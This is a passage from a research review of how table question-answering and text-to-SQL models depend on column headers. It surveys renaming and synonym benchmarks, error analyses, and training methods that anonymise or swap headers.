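When Cho and colleagues replaced a header, they put the new name in both the table and the question. In practice, often only one of the two changes. A company may start calling its revenue "turnover" while analysts still ask about "revenue". A model then has to match the two words before it can find the right numbers. Several studies measure how much this kind of renaming hurts performance, and a few give evidence about which step fails.

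### Five steps from question to answer

Suppose the renamed table looks like this:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnover | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| costs | 50 | 60 | 75 |

To answer "What was the percentage change in revenue from 2019 to 2020?", a system has to:

1. match "revenue" to the row called "turnover"
2. select the cells for 2019 and 2020
3. choose the operations, a subtraction followed by a division
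4. put the numbers in the right order
5. calculate the result

An error at each step looks different in the output:

| Step that fails | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | `subtract(120, 100), divide(#0, 100)` | 0.2 |
| Matching | `subtract(75, 60), divide(#0, 60)` | 0.25 |
| Cell selection | `subtract(120, 80), divide(#0, 80)` | 0.5 |
| Operation | `add(120, 100)` | 220 |
| Order | `subtract(100, 120), divide(#0, 120)` | −0.167 |
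| Calculation | a number without a program | 0.02, for example |

The last error can occur only if the model works out the answer itself, because systems that write programs leave the arithmetic to software.

A test that scores only the final number can miss a matching error. If costs had risen from 60 to 72, the program with the matching error would also have given 0.2.

The steps can also affect one another. FinQA's notation puts an operation's name before its numbers, so the model has to write `subtract` or `add` before it writes any cell. If it has not yet identified the row the question is about, it may choose the wrong operation as well as the wrong row.

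### Human-written synonyms and abbreviations

For *ROBUT*, Zhao and colleagues hired 15 graduate students to alter tables and questions from existing datasets. For the synonym test, the students renamed columns with help from an online thesaurus, changing "runner-up" to "second place", for example. For the abbreviation test, they took short forms of the column names from a website and used only those that suited the table. The questions stayed the same in both tests.

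The study compared four models fine-tuned on WikiTableQuestions. TAPAS is a version of BERT with extra inputs that mark each cell's position in the table. TableFormer modifies TAPAS to make it less sensitive to the order of rows and columns. TAPEX and OmniTab use a general text model without any special design for tables, although both had further training on tables before fine-tuning. The models lost the following numbers of percentage points, from starting accuracies of between 43% and 61%:

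| Model | Synonyms | Abbreviations | Shuffled rows | Shuffled columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 6.2 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| TableFormer | 5.9 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| TAPEX | 5.9 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| OmniTab | 4.5 | 2.8 | 9.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-3 received two worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. It lost 1.8 points when columns were renamed with synonyms and 2.3 when they were renamed with abbreviations, though on samples of only 200 questions.

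Shuffling the rows or columns made almost no difference to TableFormer's accuracy, but renaming the columns lowered it about as much as it lowered TAPAS's. TableFormer's design helps it keep track of which cells belong together when they move, but doesn't help it recognise "second place" as another name for "runner-up".

Zhao and colleagues also report robustness accuracy, which counts only the questions that a model could answer before the change:

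robustness accuracy = (questions answered correctly both before and after) / (questions answered correctly before)

Robustness accuracy reveals changes that cancel out in ordinary accuracy. When column names were abbreviated, TableFormer's accuracy fell from 45.3% to 37.1%, and its robustness accuracy was 76.9%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered about 35 correctly both times (45.3 × 0.769). About 10 went from right to wrong and about 2 from wrong to right, for a net fall of about 8.

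Renaming columns hurt the models more on another part of the benchmark, which uses questions from WikiSQL. The four fine-tuned models lost between 11.6 and 19.0 points with synonyms and between 8.9 and 23.3 with abbreviations. TableFormer again lost almost nothing when the rows or columns moved. WikiSQL's questions are simpler and mostly require picking out the right rows and columns. That may be why the names matter more, since a model that misses the right column has little chance of getting the answer.

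In a further test on WikiTableQuestions, the students replaced important words in the question and left the table unchanged, which lowered the four models' scores by 3.9 to 7.0 points. Replacing headers with synonyms lowered scores by a similar amount, as one would expect if the main problem is connecting the question to the table. The comparison is only rough, because some of the replaced words referred to operations or cell contents rather than headers, and the students looked for wordings that would change a small model's answer.

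These scores don't show directly which step failed, because *ROBUT* checks only the final answer. TAPAS would allow a closer look because it uses one component to select cells and another to choose an operation. Researchers could compare both choices before and after renaming a column.

### Matching questions to database columns

Research on database queries offers more detail. In this task, called text-to-SQL, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, and database software runs it. For the average age of all French singers, the query could be:

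`SELECT avg(age) FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'`

To write the query, the model has to connect "age" with the column `age`, and "French" with the value "France" in the column `country`. Researchers use the term "schema linking" for matching question words to tables and columns. The operation, `avg`, is a separate part of the query, so a test can score columns and operations separately.

Much of the early work used Spider, a dataset whose test questions concern databases that the models did not see in training. Models did well on it, but Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, suspected that the models relied on words that appeared in both the question and the column names. The researchers made a new version, Spider-Syn, by replacing such words in the questions with synonyms. "Country", for example, often became "nation".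 The databases and the correct queries did not change.

Four models trained on the original questions lost between 21.5 and 29.1 points. The best of them, a version of RAT-SQL that uses BERT, fell from 69.7% to 48.2%. Gan and colleagues also scored this model on each part of the query. They used F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of the correct choices that the model makes:

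| Part of the query | Original questions | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` (what to return) | 0.910 | 0.699 |
| `GROUP BY` (how to group rows) | 0.816 | 0.553 |
| `WHERE` (which rows to keep) | 0.772 | 0.715 |
| `ORDER BY` (how to sort rows) | 0.831 | 0.768 |
| SQL keywords | 0.897 | 0.876 |
| `AND` / `OR` | 0.979 | 0.977 |

Performance fell most on the parts of the query that name columns. The model still chose nearly the same keywords, so it mostly built the right kind of query but put the wrong columns in it.

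*DR.SPIDER* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changed column names, for instance by replacing `country` with `nation` and shortening `ranking_points` to `rank_pts`. Seven models lost 16.5 to 23.6 points with synonyms and 10.2 to 22.9 points with abbreviations.

The same study reworded questions in two ways that help separate matching from the choice of operation. One test used synonyms for the words that point to a column, and the other used them for the words that point to an SQL keyword, so that "the highest number of flights" became "the most flights". All seven models lost more in the column test, where the average loss was 16.1 points, compared with 9.5 points in the keyword test. The tests used different questions, so the gap is not exact, but it is consistent with the results from Spider-Syn.

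### Renaming compared with other database changes

*EVOSCHEMA* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared renaming with several other ways that real databases change. It started from BIRD, whose databases are larger and more realistic than Spider's. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to suggest new names that fitted the context. In a medical database, for example, "SEX" became "Gender" and "Birthday" became "Date of Birth". They kept the questions the same and updated the correct queries to use the new names.

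They fine-tuned four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on the original data. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the correct result:

| Change to the database | Code Llama | Mistral | Llama 3 | SQLCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 59 | 55 | 58 |
| Columns renamed | 54 | 55 | 49 | 56 |
| Tables renamed | 56 | 55 | 52 | 56 |
| Columns added | 57 | 56 | 52 | 55 |
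| Tables added | 40 | 39 | 37 | 40 |
| Tables split | 38 | 36 | 40 | 43 |
| Tables merged | 43 | 45 | 42 | 47 |

Renaming columns lowered scores by 2 to 6 points, compared with 18 to 20 for adding irrelevant tables and 15 to 23 for splitting tables. Renaming lowered the score of GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned, by 2 points.

The researchers dropped questions whose correct query would not run on the altered database, so the test sets range from 1,068 questions for the original databases to 569 for merged tables. Small differences in results could therefore come from which questions remained. But all four models did worse with renamed columns, and people who checked 200 queries for each type of change found a similar pattern. They judged 65% of Code Llama's queries correct on the original databases, 57% with renamed columns and 46% with added tables.

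These losses from renaming are much smaller than those in *DR.SPIDER*, at least partly because the tests were designed differently. *DR.SPIDER* kept only questions whose correct query used a renamed column. *EVOSCHEMA* chose the columns to rename at random, so many questions could be answered without them. Its average loss therefore understates the effect on questions that did depend on a renamed column.

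Added tables hurt the models largely because of a different shortcut, which they learned in training and which had nothing to do with the tables' names. During fine-tuning, the models saw only the tables that a question required. Zhang and colleagues found from the errors that the models tended to use every table in the input, relevant or not. When they put irrelevant tables into Code Llama's training data, its score for choosing the right tables on this test rose from 57.9 to 88.0. The ranking of changes in *EVOSCHEMA* therefore depends partly on how the researchers prepared the training data.

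Zhang and colleagues also calculated separate F1 scores for the columns and tables in each query, using nearly the same questions before and after renaming. With renamed columns, the column score fell by 4.2 to 6.9 points, which confirms that the models chose the wrong columns more often in the matching step.

When the columns were renamed but the tables kept their names, the table score fell by 4.4 to 6.2 points. When the tables were renamed, it fell by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. The models apparently recognised a table more by its columns than by its name. An error in matching one name can therefore cause errors in other choices.

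If fine-tuning made a model dependent on particular names, renaming should hurt more when the model has trained on the same database. In *EVOSCHEMA*, renaming lowered Code Llama's column score by 2.1 points when training and test questions came from the same databases, and by 4.2 points when they came from different ones. The two settings used different test questions, but the result gives no evidence that familiarity with the old names made the new ones harder to handle.

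### Names that suggest the wrong operation

Matching errors are more common in these studies, but models can also choose the wrong operation. *UniRPG* (Zhou, Bao and colleagues, 2022) trained a program-writing system on TAT-QA, a set of 16,552 questions about tables and text from financial reports. The programs use separate commands to extract numbers and to calculate with them, so the source of an error is easy to see. Of the system's errors, 62% involved extracting the wrong numbers or text, 20% involved the wrong operation, and the remaining 18% included mistakes about scale, such as thousands instead of millions.

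One of the operation errors came from the word "average" in the name of a quantity. For the question "What is the average USD-EUR exchange rate in FY 2019?", the system computed an average, but the correct calculation was a division, 70.07 / 80.82.

Many financial names contain such words, including "total assets" and "net change in cash". If the "turnover" row became "total turnover" and the question used the same phrase, a model might add the values when it should calculate the percentage change. Renaming can therefore add or remove a misleading hint about the operation, even if the model never learned to associate the old name with a calculation. Zhou and colleagues did not rename anything, so their results show ordinary errors, not the effect of renaming.

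Their study also includes an example of the ordering error. A table gave a balance of 1,626 at the start of one fiscal year and 1,264 at the start of the next, and the question asked for the change. An older system called TAGOP answered 362 instead of −362. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 questions that TAGOP got wrong and their own system got right, and attributed 60% of TAGOP's errors on them to the wrong order. TAGOP used a separate classifier to decide the order, so this share is weak evidence about other systems. The order is usually clear when columns have year names such as 2019 and 2020. If a table labels the same years "current" and "prior", a model has to infer the order from the meaning of the words.

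A vague header can lead to the wrong operation too. In *SYNTQA*, Zhang, Luu and Zhao (2024) compared text-to-SQL systems with models that give the answer directly, and found that the SQL systems relied mostly on headers while the others relied more on cell contents. One question asked whether Greenland or Mexico finished higher in 2000. The column was called "2000" and listed Greenland as 3rd and Mexico as 5th. The SQL system found the right column but looked for the larger number, so it answered Mexico. The direct-answer model chose Greenland. A clearer header, such as "rank in 2000", might have helped the SQL system choose the right operation.

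In *SYNTQA*'s other example, the SQL system chose the wrong column because of its header. Asked which tour was in Singapore, it returned 2 from the "Tour" column. The correct answer, "Singapore Super Series", was in the "Title" column.

*DR.SPIDER* contains a case in which renaming a column disrupted the operation. PICARD, the most accurate of the seven models, wrote a correct query for a question about the three youngest winners of tennis matches. After the column `winner_name` was renamed `champ_name`, its query no longer expressed "3 youngest winners", although the players' ages and the meaning of "youngest" had not changed. The link between the word "winners" and the column name had probably helped the model interpret the rest of the phrase. But PICARD also failed when the column names stayed the same and the question asked for eight winners instead of three. It looked for winners aged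 eight, so its interpretation of the question was already fragile before the renaming.

### Finding the table or row in the first place

Renaming can also cause errors during retrieval, before the generator runs. If the retriever in the FinQA pipeline fails to connect "revenue" with "the turnover of 2019 is 100", the generator never receives the row. The output may then look the same as if the generator had made a matching error.

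*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, the 2026 study in which two retrieval models were more sensitive to a new header than to new cell contents, also shows how much these models rely on general resemblance. It uses 637 tables in groups with very similar columns, where only one table in a group can answer a given question. The best retrieval model ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of the questions, but the right table first for only 18.2%.

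In another test, the researchers shuffled the values within each column, so that the cells in a row no longer belonged together. One model's score for finding the right table fell only from 0.371 to 0.314. Retrieval models of this kind respond much more to a table's topic and vocabulary than to how its cells relate to each other.

Retrieval mistakes carry over to the answer. A language model reached an F1 score of 0.755 on the questions when given the right table, but only 0.330 when given the five tables that the best retrieval model ranked highest. Such mistakes could become more frequent if a renamed header no longer resembles the question. The study does not measure this, because its renaming test measures whether a model can tell an altered table from the original and does not change how well the question's wording fits the right table. Rewriting the questions in another form, such as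 a statement or a fixed template, made little difference to retrieval. This is some evidence that retrieval models can handle rewording, but a synonym for a column name may be harder for them than a new sentence form.

### How much of the damage comes from matching

The best estimate comes from Gan and colleagues, who restored the match between question and column without retraining the model. They gave each column a list of alternative names, which included the synonyms in the new questions. If the question contained "nation", the column `country` appeared in the model's input as "nation". Accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, compared with 69.7% on the original questions. Matching the wording alone therefore recovered 14.4 of the 21.5 lost points, about two thirds.

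The true share may be higher, because the method itself lowered accuracy on the original questions from 69.7% to 67.4%. Measured against 67.4%, the remaining loss from synonyms is only 4.8 points.

The scores for the `SELECT` part of the query, which contains both columns and functions such as `avg`, also suggest that synonyms mainly caused wrong columns rather than wrong functions. With synonyms in the questions, the F1 score for this part fell by 0.211. When Gan and colleagues scored only the columns, it fell by 0.214. If the synonyms had also caused many wrong functions, the first drop would have been clearly larger than the second. Some wrong functions could still be hidden, since a wrong function attached to a wrong column lowers the score only once.

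In this experiment, matching errors caused at least two thirds of the damage, and the choice of operation contributed little. That estimate applies to RAT-SQL, a 2020 system that was unusually sensitive to changes in wording because it was designed to compare question words with column names. Results from the other studies point in the same direction but do not give a share. *EVOSCHEMA* scores the choice of columns and tables but not the choice of operations, and *ROBUT* scores neither step.

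The estimate also does not carry over to the financial models that Cho and colleagues tested. Their new headers also appeared in the question, which should leave fewer matching errors. The models also had more opportunity to link headers to operations, because names such as "revenue" recur throughout FinQA's training and test questions, while Spider's test databases are new to the model. Operation errors could therefore make up a larger share of the errors caused by renaming in the financial tests, but nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

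## Whether prompted and larger models depend on headers too

Most of the models in the header tests so far were trained on one narrow dataset. If narrow training causes the dependence on headers, it should be weaker in models trained on many kinds of tables and in general models that receive the table in a prompt, without extra training. If the dependence comes from how language models read tables, all of these models should show it.

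Names affect the output of all three kinds of model, but harmless renaming seems to have little effect on recent general models. Ambiguous names cause them much more trouble. Few of the tests cover which operation a model chooses, so most measure dependence on names in general rather than a specific link, such as the one between "revenue" and percentage change.

Cho and colleagues' own results cannot settle the question, because LLaMA answered too few questions correctly without fine-tuning for the comparison to be informative.

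### Fine-tuning on very many tables

*Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) introduces TabuLa-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on data from a collection of about four million tables. The model predicts the value of one column in a row from the values of the others. For a weather table, it might read "The precipitation is 1.0" and similar sentences about the date and temperature, then choose between sun, rain and snow. The prompt can also include completed rows from the same table as examples.

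This training gave the model little incentive to tie a column name to one output. Software randomly chose which of the suitable columns the model had to predict, so "precipitation" could be the target in one table and an input in another. The model also trained on each table at most once.

Gardner and colleagues tested how much the model depended on column names, using a benchmark of 169 datasets with mostly informative names. They replaced the names with X1, X2 and so on, called the column to predict Y, and left the values unchanged. On the tables for which 16 examples fitted into the prompt, the real names raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. With 32 examples, the model did equally well with and without the real names.

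Gardner and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the values as the number of examples grows. After enough rows in which X2 is high and Y is "rain", it matters little that X2 stands for precipitation. Part of the change may also come from which tables are tested. The prompt holds at most 8,192 tokens, so only tables with few columns leave room for 32 examples, and column names may matter less in those tables.

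The prompt also still listed the possible answers, and a model choosing between "sun", "rain" and "snow" can guess what Y means. But a gain of 3 to 5 points may not come from a shortcut. Knowing that a column contains temperatures is useful for predicting snow, and a person would also do worse without that information.

### A larger loss for the same model

A later test found that TabuLa-8B depends more on column names. In *Data Language Models*, Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026) compared it with Schema-1, a model from their own company, SchemaLabs. They used 20 numerical datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and removed the column names. They measured ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

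| Model | With names | Without names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabuLa-8B | 0.9367 | 0.8658 | 0.0709 |
| ConTextTab | 0.9289 | 0.8541 | 0.0748 |
| Schema-1 | 0.9435 | 0.9318 | 0.0117 |

ConTextTab is another model that reads column names. TabuLa-8B's score with column names is its published score without them plus the published drop from removing them.

A loss in ROC-AUC is not directly comparable with a loss in accuracy, and the two tests also treated names differently. TabuLa-8B learned from sentences of the form "the [name] is [value]". A name like X1 fits this form, but a missing name breaks it, which could hurt the model regardless of what the name meant. Erol and colleagues also tried random strings as names, which would make a closer comparison, but they give numerical losses only for missing names. They also don't say how many example rows TabuLa-8B received, although this number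 made a large difference in the earlier study.

The loss is surprisingly large for these datasets. Gardner and colleagues point out that OpenML tables often have column names such as "Var1", which carry no information. Perhaps the 20 tables in the later test had more informative names than most.

Erol and colleagues write that Schema-1 without names beats both competitors with names, but in their own figures TabuLa-8B with names scored higher, at 0.9367 against 0.9318. They also cite the earlier study as evidence that such models get substantially worse without meaningful names, although Gardner and colleagues concluded from it that TabuLa-8B is robust. Both teams were promoting their own model, which is another reason for caution. The earlier result is the better estimate of what happens when arbitrary names replace real ones, because its method is clearer and it covers more datasets. The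 later result leaves open the possibility that removing names altogether does more harm.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same data

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, compared prompting with fine-tuning in a task where names carry no information at all. They generated artificial data from the formula

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₁₀X₁₀ + ε

where the β values are fixed numbers between 0 and 1 and ε is a small random error. GPT-4o-mini had to predict Y from the ten inputs. In some runs, it received 10, 20 or 500 examples in the prompt. In others, the researchers fine-tuned it on 4,000 examples. They then changed the names of the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on, and calculated

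sensitivity = |average error after − average error before| / average error before

The results for two ways of drawing the inputs were:

| Distribution of inputs | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26.06% | 28.00% | 29.47% | 2.19% |
| Exponential | 82.06% | 39.68% | 5.76% | 2.39% |

The formula doesn't show whether the predictions got better or worse. If the change of 82.06% was an increase, the average error rose from 0.875 to about 1.593. Always predicting the average Y would give about the same error, 1.587.

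The fine-tuned model apparently trained on the new names before the researchers tested it with them, whereas the names changed after training for the models that Cho and colleagues tested. This difference may explain why these figures seem to suggest that fine-tuning makes a model less dependent on names. In both studies, the choice of names mattered little when the training and test data used the same kind of name.

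The new names' effect on the fine-tuned model is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Fine-tuning again with a different random seed changed the error on normal inputs by 5.12%, more than twice as much as the new names did. But fine-tuning didn't make the model robust in general. Writing the same data in JSON, a common data format, changed its error by 23.78%.

Not every prompted model is as sensitive to new names as GPT-4o-mini. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius repeated the test with Llama-3-8B-instruct and exponential inputs. New names changed the model's error by 2.82% with 10 examples and 0.80% with 20.

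Reinforcement learning, another training method, rewards a model for good answers among those it tries. No published study appears to compare it with supervised fine-tuning on table tasks with changed headers. The closest is *Reasoning-Table*, in which Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways. On FinQA, the model answered 57.36% of questions correctly after supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, 63.38% after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning and 66.87% after reinforcement learning. When Lei and colleagues reordered rows and columns, performance fell by 15.22% after supervised fine-tuning, while the model trained with reinforcement learning adapted better.

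Reordering a table doesn't change its headers, so the result doesn't show whether models depend on them. Training with rewards may not remove the dependence, since models trained this way were earlier found to also tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract.

### Synonyms and recent general models

In the older renaming tests, GPT-3 (in *ROBUT*) and GPT-4 (in *EVOSCHEMA*) lost somewhat less performance than most of the fine-tuned models. But they were also much larger, so their smaller losses may not be due to the lack of fine-tuning.

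More recently, *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about spreadsheets and other data files. The models could write and run code. In 96 cases, the researchers replaced an important header with a synonym and left the question and the data unchanged. They accepted only strict synonyms. For example, "supplier" could not become "service provider", because one table could reasonably contain both as separate columns.

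The benchmark counts how often a change makes a model fail on a question it had answered correctly before. Across the twelve kinds of change that preserved the answer, the average failure rate was 9.10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 13.23% for GPT-5.5 and 36.99% for the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Synonyms, shuffled rows and shuffled columns were among the least harmful changes.

The most harmful change for every model was adding rows labelled as summaries, test records or other entries that were not real observations. Neural Programmer had a similar problem with total rows in medal tables. For recent models, deciding which rows to include appears to be harder than recognising a renamed column.

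These failure rates probably overstate the effect of the changes. They include only questions that a model got right at first, and a model whose answers vary from run to run would get some of those wrong on a second try even if nothing had changed.

A test that reports only overall accuracy has the opposite problem. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) found this with GPT-6 Luna and six other models. Four of the seven were decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The researchers rewrote requests in 21 ways that kept their content. They did not rename columns, so the study doesn't measure dependence on headers, but its results matter for anyone who wants to measure it.

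In a task where models assigned a table row to a class, 31.7% to 42.8% of decisions, depending on the model, changed under at least one rewrite of the table's format or column order. Overall performance often barely changed, because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled out changes from wrong to right. Even without a rewrite, sending the same request again changed 2% to 9% of decisions by the models with public weights. A header test should therefore count changed answers in both directions and compare them with the changes that occur when nothing is renamed.

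In the study's original requests, each row was a list of values, separate from the column names. Six of the seven models performed worst with this format. Several of the alternatives, such as "The Recency is 21.0", put each name next to its value. This hints that recent models may still use a nearby name more easily than they match a value to a name by counting positions.

### Headers that are false or ambiguous

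A synonym changes the wording of a header but leaves it true. Other changes make a header false, and a model that trusts it will give the wrong answer unless it notices a contradiction in the table. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested this with a medal table in which two headers had traded places. Two of its rows were:

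| Nation | Total | Silver | Bronze | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Italy | 11 | 15 | 3 | 29 |

The question was which country had the most medals. A model that relies on the headers finds 20 in the "Total" column and answers the Netherlands. But a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, and 11 + 15 + 3 = 29, so the column called "Gold" must contain the totals, and the correct answer is Italy.

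The dataset has 50 tables, and 22 of them have errors of meaning such as swapped headers or wrong units. The other 28 have shifted rows or columns and similar faults in layout. Dutta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model got it right in at least one of three attempts. Without any warning about errors, the models that received the tables as text did as follows:

| Model | Kind of model | Correct on the 50 original tables | Correct on the 22 tables with errors of meaning |
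|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | general | 48 to 50 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general | 37 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general | 25 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | general | 16 | 3 |
| TableGPT2-7B | fine-tuned on tables | 24 | 4 |
| TableLLM-7B | fine-tuned on tables | 16 | 3 |

The two fine-tuned models and the general models of the same size all did badly, and Mistral-7B and TableLLM-7B had identical scores. General ability therefore seems to matter more here than fine-tuning on tables, although a difference of a few questions means little in a set of 22. Dutta and colleagues don't report results for swapped headers separately, so it is unclear how many of GPT-5.2's two errors involved them.

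Relying on a false header is a different error from associating a header with an operation. In the medal example, a model can choose the right operation, finding the highest total, but apply it to the wrong column. Most headers are accurate, so relying on them is reasonable until the numbers contradict them. GPT-5.2's score suggests that a strong general model can often detect such a contradiction.

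Recent models do far worse when a header is ambiguous and nothing in the table resolves the ambiguity. *TrustDABench* includes 208 cases in which two different columns were given the same name. For example, the columns for sales in Europe and sales in Asia might both be renamed "sales". A question about sales in Asia then has no reliable answer, so the model should refuse or ask which column is meant. It gets one point for doing either and half a point if it mentions the problem but answers anyway.

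No model scored above 2.16% on these cases. The models did better when information was missing rather than contradictory, but still averaged only 16.49%. Shi and colleagues examined the failures across all kinds of unanswerable question in one of their two source datasets, and found that in 74.8% of them the model answered without mentioning a problem. The models tended to continue once they had found a calculation that would run. If two columns are called "sales", the calculation runs with either one, and a matching name seems to be enough for the model to go ahead.

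## Training on changed headers

Fine-tuning ties a header to an operation because the header helps predict the operation in the training data. If the headers keep changing, they stop being useful for prediction. Researchers have tried replacing them with arbitrary words, other real headers and synonyms. Each kind of replacement trains the model on a different task.

### A new name in every example

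In TaNOS, Cho and colleagues give every training example its own mapping φ from headers to tokens from BERT's vocabulary. The mapping is one-to-one, so two headers in a table never receive the same token. It applies to both the table T and the question Q:

T′ = φ(T), Q′ = φ(Q)

For the revenue table with a row for costs, φ might turn "revenue" into "lantern", "costs" into "pillow", 2019 into "copper" and 2020 into "velvet":

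| | copper | velvet |
|---|---|---|
| lantern | 100 | 120 |
| pillow | 60 | 75 |

The question is now about "lantern", and the correct program stays the same. The mapping has to be one-to-one because the question would be ambiguous if both rows were called "lantern".

In the next example, "lantern" might stand for costs, and the question might ask for a total. With a fixed mapping, in which "lantern" always replaced "revenue", it would appear with percentage change just as often as "revenue" did, and the model would only have a new name to memorise. With a fresh mapping for each example, "lantern" would stand for revenue about as often as for restructuring costs in the invented training data, so it would appear with each operation half the time and would not help predict the operation. Cho and colleagues chose fresh mappings for this reason, but they report no comparison with a fixed one.

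Researchers replaced names in text before they changed headers in tables. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) tested whether models could fill in a missing name after reading a news article. A model trained on the Daily Mail could often predict that "cancer" was the disease someone hoped to cure without reading the article. The researchers therefore replaced names with markers and shuffled the markers every time they loaded an example. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) used the same method for characters and places in stories, so that models could not learn to associate a marker with a particular character or place.

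How the new names are assigned can matter too. *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (2020) considers two ways to replace rare variable names in computer code. One numbers the placeholders in order of appearance (VAR1, VAR2 and so on), and the other picks them at random. Numbering in order would be risky for financial tables. Revenue is often in the top row, so VAR1 would often replace revenue, and the model could learn to link VAR1 with percentage change instead.

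Anonymisation can also remove too much information, such as the order of the years. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem in pretraining text by replacing names with placeholders that change from document to document but still show the type of thing named. It leaves dates and numbers unchanged. A similar rule for tables would replace "revenue" with a placeholder but keep 2019.

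*Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training* (2026) gives a simplified mathematical account of why masking names could help. It assumes that a model stores names and relations in separate parameters. Training on an example with masked names then changes only the parameters for relations, which many examples share, so the updates vary less between examples. Real language models don't separate the two so neatly, as the paper acknowledges, so a header's influence may be harder to remove than the account implies.

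### What anonymised pretraining adds

TaNOS uses anonymised headers only in an extra stage of pretraining, a single pass over the synthetic questions of NumReason-500. Ordinary fine-tuning with real headers follows. The model can therefore still learn to link headers with operations during fine-tuning, and the method works only if what the model learned from anonymised headers carries over.

The extra stage also gives the model 70,000 more questions to practise on, which could help by itself. To separate the two effects, Cho and colleagues pretrained one model on the original headers and another on anonymised ones. They then fine-tuned both on 10% of the questions from one of the four fields with swapped headers. These are the published program accuracies, in percent:

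| Field used for fine-tuning | Test | No extra pretraining | Original headers | Anonymised headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | cross-domain | 29.77 | 29.36 | 36.80 |
| | in-domain | 42.05 | 42.44 | 43.72 |
| Biology | cross-domain | 27.21 | 28.57 | 30.89 |
| | in-domain | 42.82 | 40.77 | 42.69 |
| Legal | cross-domain | 30.72 | 31.91 | 36.84 |
| | in-domain | 40.64 | 39.74 | 42.95 |
| Scientific | cross-domain | 27.87 | 30.04 | 36.11 |
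| | in-domain | 36.28 | 41.67 | 43.72 |

Pretraining on the original headers barely changed cross-domain accuracy, which fell slightly for the mechanical model and rose by 1 to 2 points for the others. Anonymising the headers in the same data added another 2.3 to 7.4 points, so the benefit came from the changed names rather than the extra training.

Even so, the models depended on familiar headers. When the field changed, they scored an average of 11.6 points lower without extra pretraining and still 8.1 points lower with anonymised pretraining.

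Nearly all of the biology model's 2.3-point gain came from the test with arbitrary tokens as headers, where its accuracy rose from 28.97% to 36.15%. On headers from the other three fields, which include law and engineering, its average accuracy rose only from 27.7% to 28.2%. The other three models improved on both kinds of header. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know whether biology is a real exception.

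It is also unclear what the models learned from anonymised headers. NumReason-500 contained few links between headers and operations for anonymisation to break, so the anonymised questions may mainly have taught the models to find a row by matching an unfamiliar word in the question with the same word in the table. That skill would raise program accuracy in these tests, where the new name always appears in both places, but it would not help when an analyst asks about "revenue" and the table has "turnover".

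The benefit disappeared on the 122 expert-written biology questions, whose tables had new layouts. After fine-tuning on all the financial data, the model with anonymised pretraining scored 59.84%, compared with 62.30% for fine-tuning alone and 61.48% after pretraining on the original headers. The highest and lowest scores differ by only three questions, so the test doesn't show that anonymisation did harm. But it also gives no sign of a benefit on real tables from another field, which the method is meant for. Cho and colleagues conclude that anonymisation offers little by itself when table structure changes.

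Results also varied little on MultiHiertt, which has several tables per document. Models fine-tuned on all of its training data scored 61.96% without extra pretraining, 61.96% with extra pretraining on the original headers and 63.44% with extra pretraining on anonymised ones. With 10% of the data, the original headers did slightly better than the anonymised ones, 55.27% against 54.77%. Anonymisation helped a little more when combined with operation sketches, the short formulas that are the other main part of TaNOS. A system with sketches and 10% of the FinQA data scored 75.38% without anonymisation and 77.44% with it.

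### Swapping headers in logical forms

Liu and colleagues also change headers during training, replacing them with the names of other columns. Their program takes a header in a logical form, looks for the same word in the reference sentence and replaces it in both. In one example, "attendance" becomes "assist", a statistic from team sports, so a sentence about the highest attendance becomes one about the highest assist. The operation doesn't change, so `argmax` now appears with a header it rarely accompanies. The program skips examples whose sentence doesn't contain the exact header.

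Replacing headers at random could produce absurd combinations, such as "the highest nation". To limit these, the researchers sort headers into strings, numbers and times, and replace each header only with another of the same type. In their causal graph, the swaps remove the influence of the annotators' preferences, because a random draw now determines which header appears with `argmax`.

They combine this with a change to the model itself. Normally, each token in the logical form can draw on every other token the model is able to see. The new version adds a mask that follows the brackets. In

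`hop { argmax { all_rows ; attendance } ; date }`

`argmax` can attend to its own arguments, `all_rows` and "attendance", but not to "date", which belongs to `hop`. If A holds the usual attention scores and M has a 1 for each permitted pair and a 0 for the rest, the masked attention is

Â = softmax(M ⊙ A)

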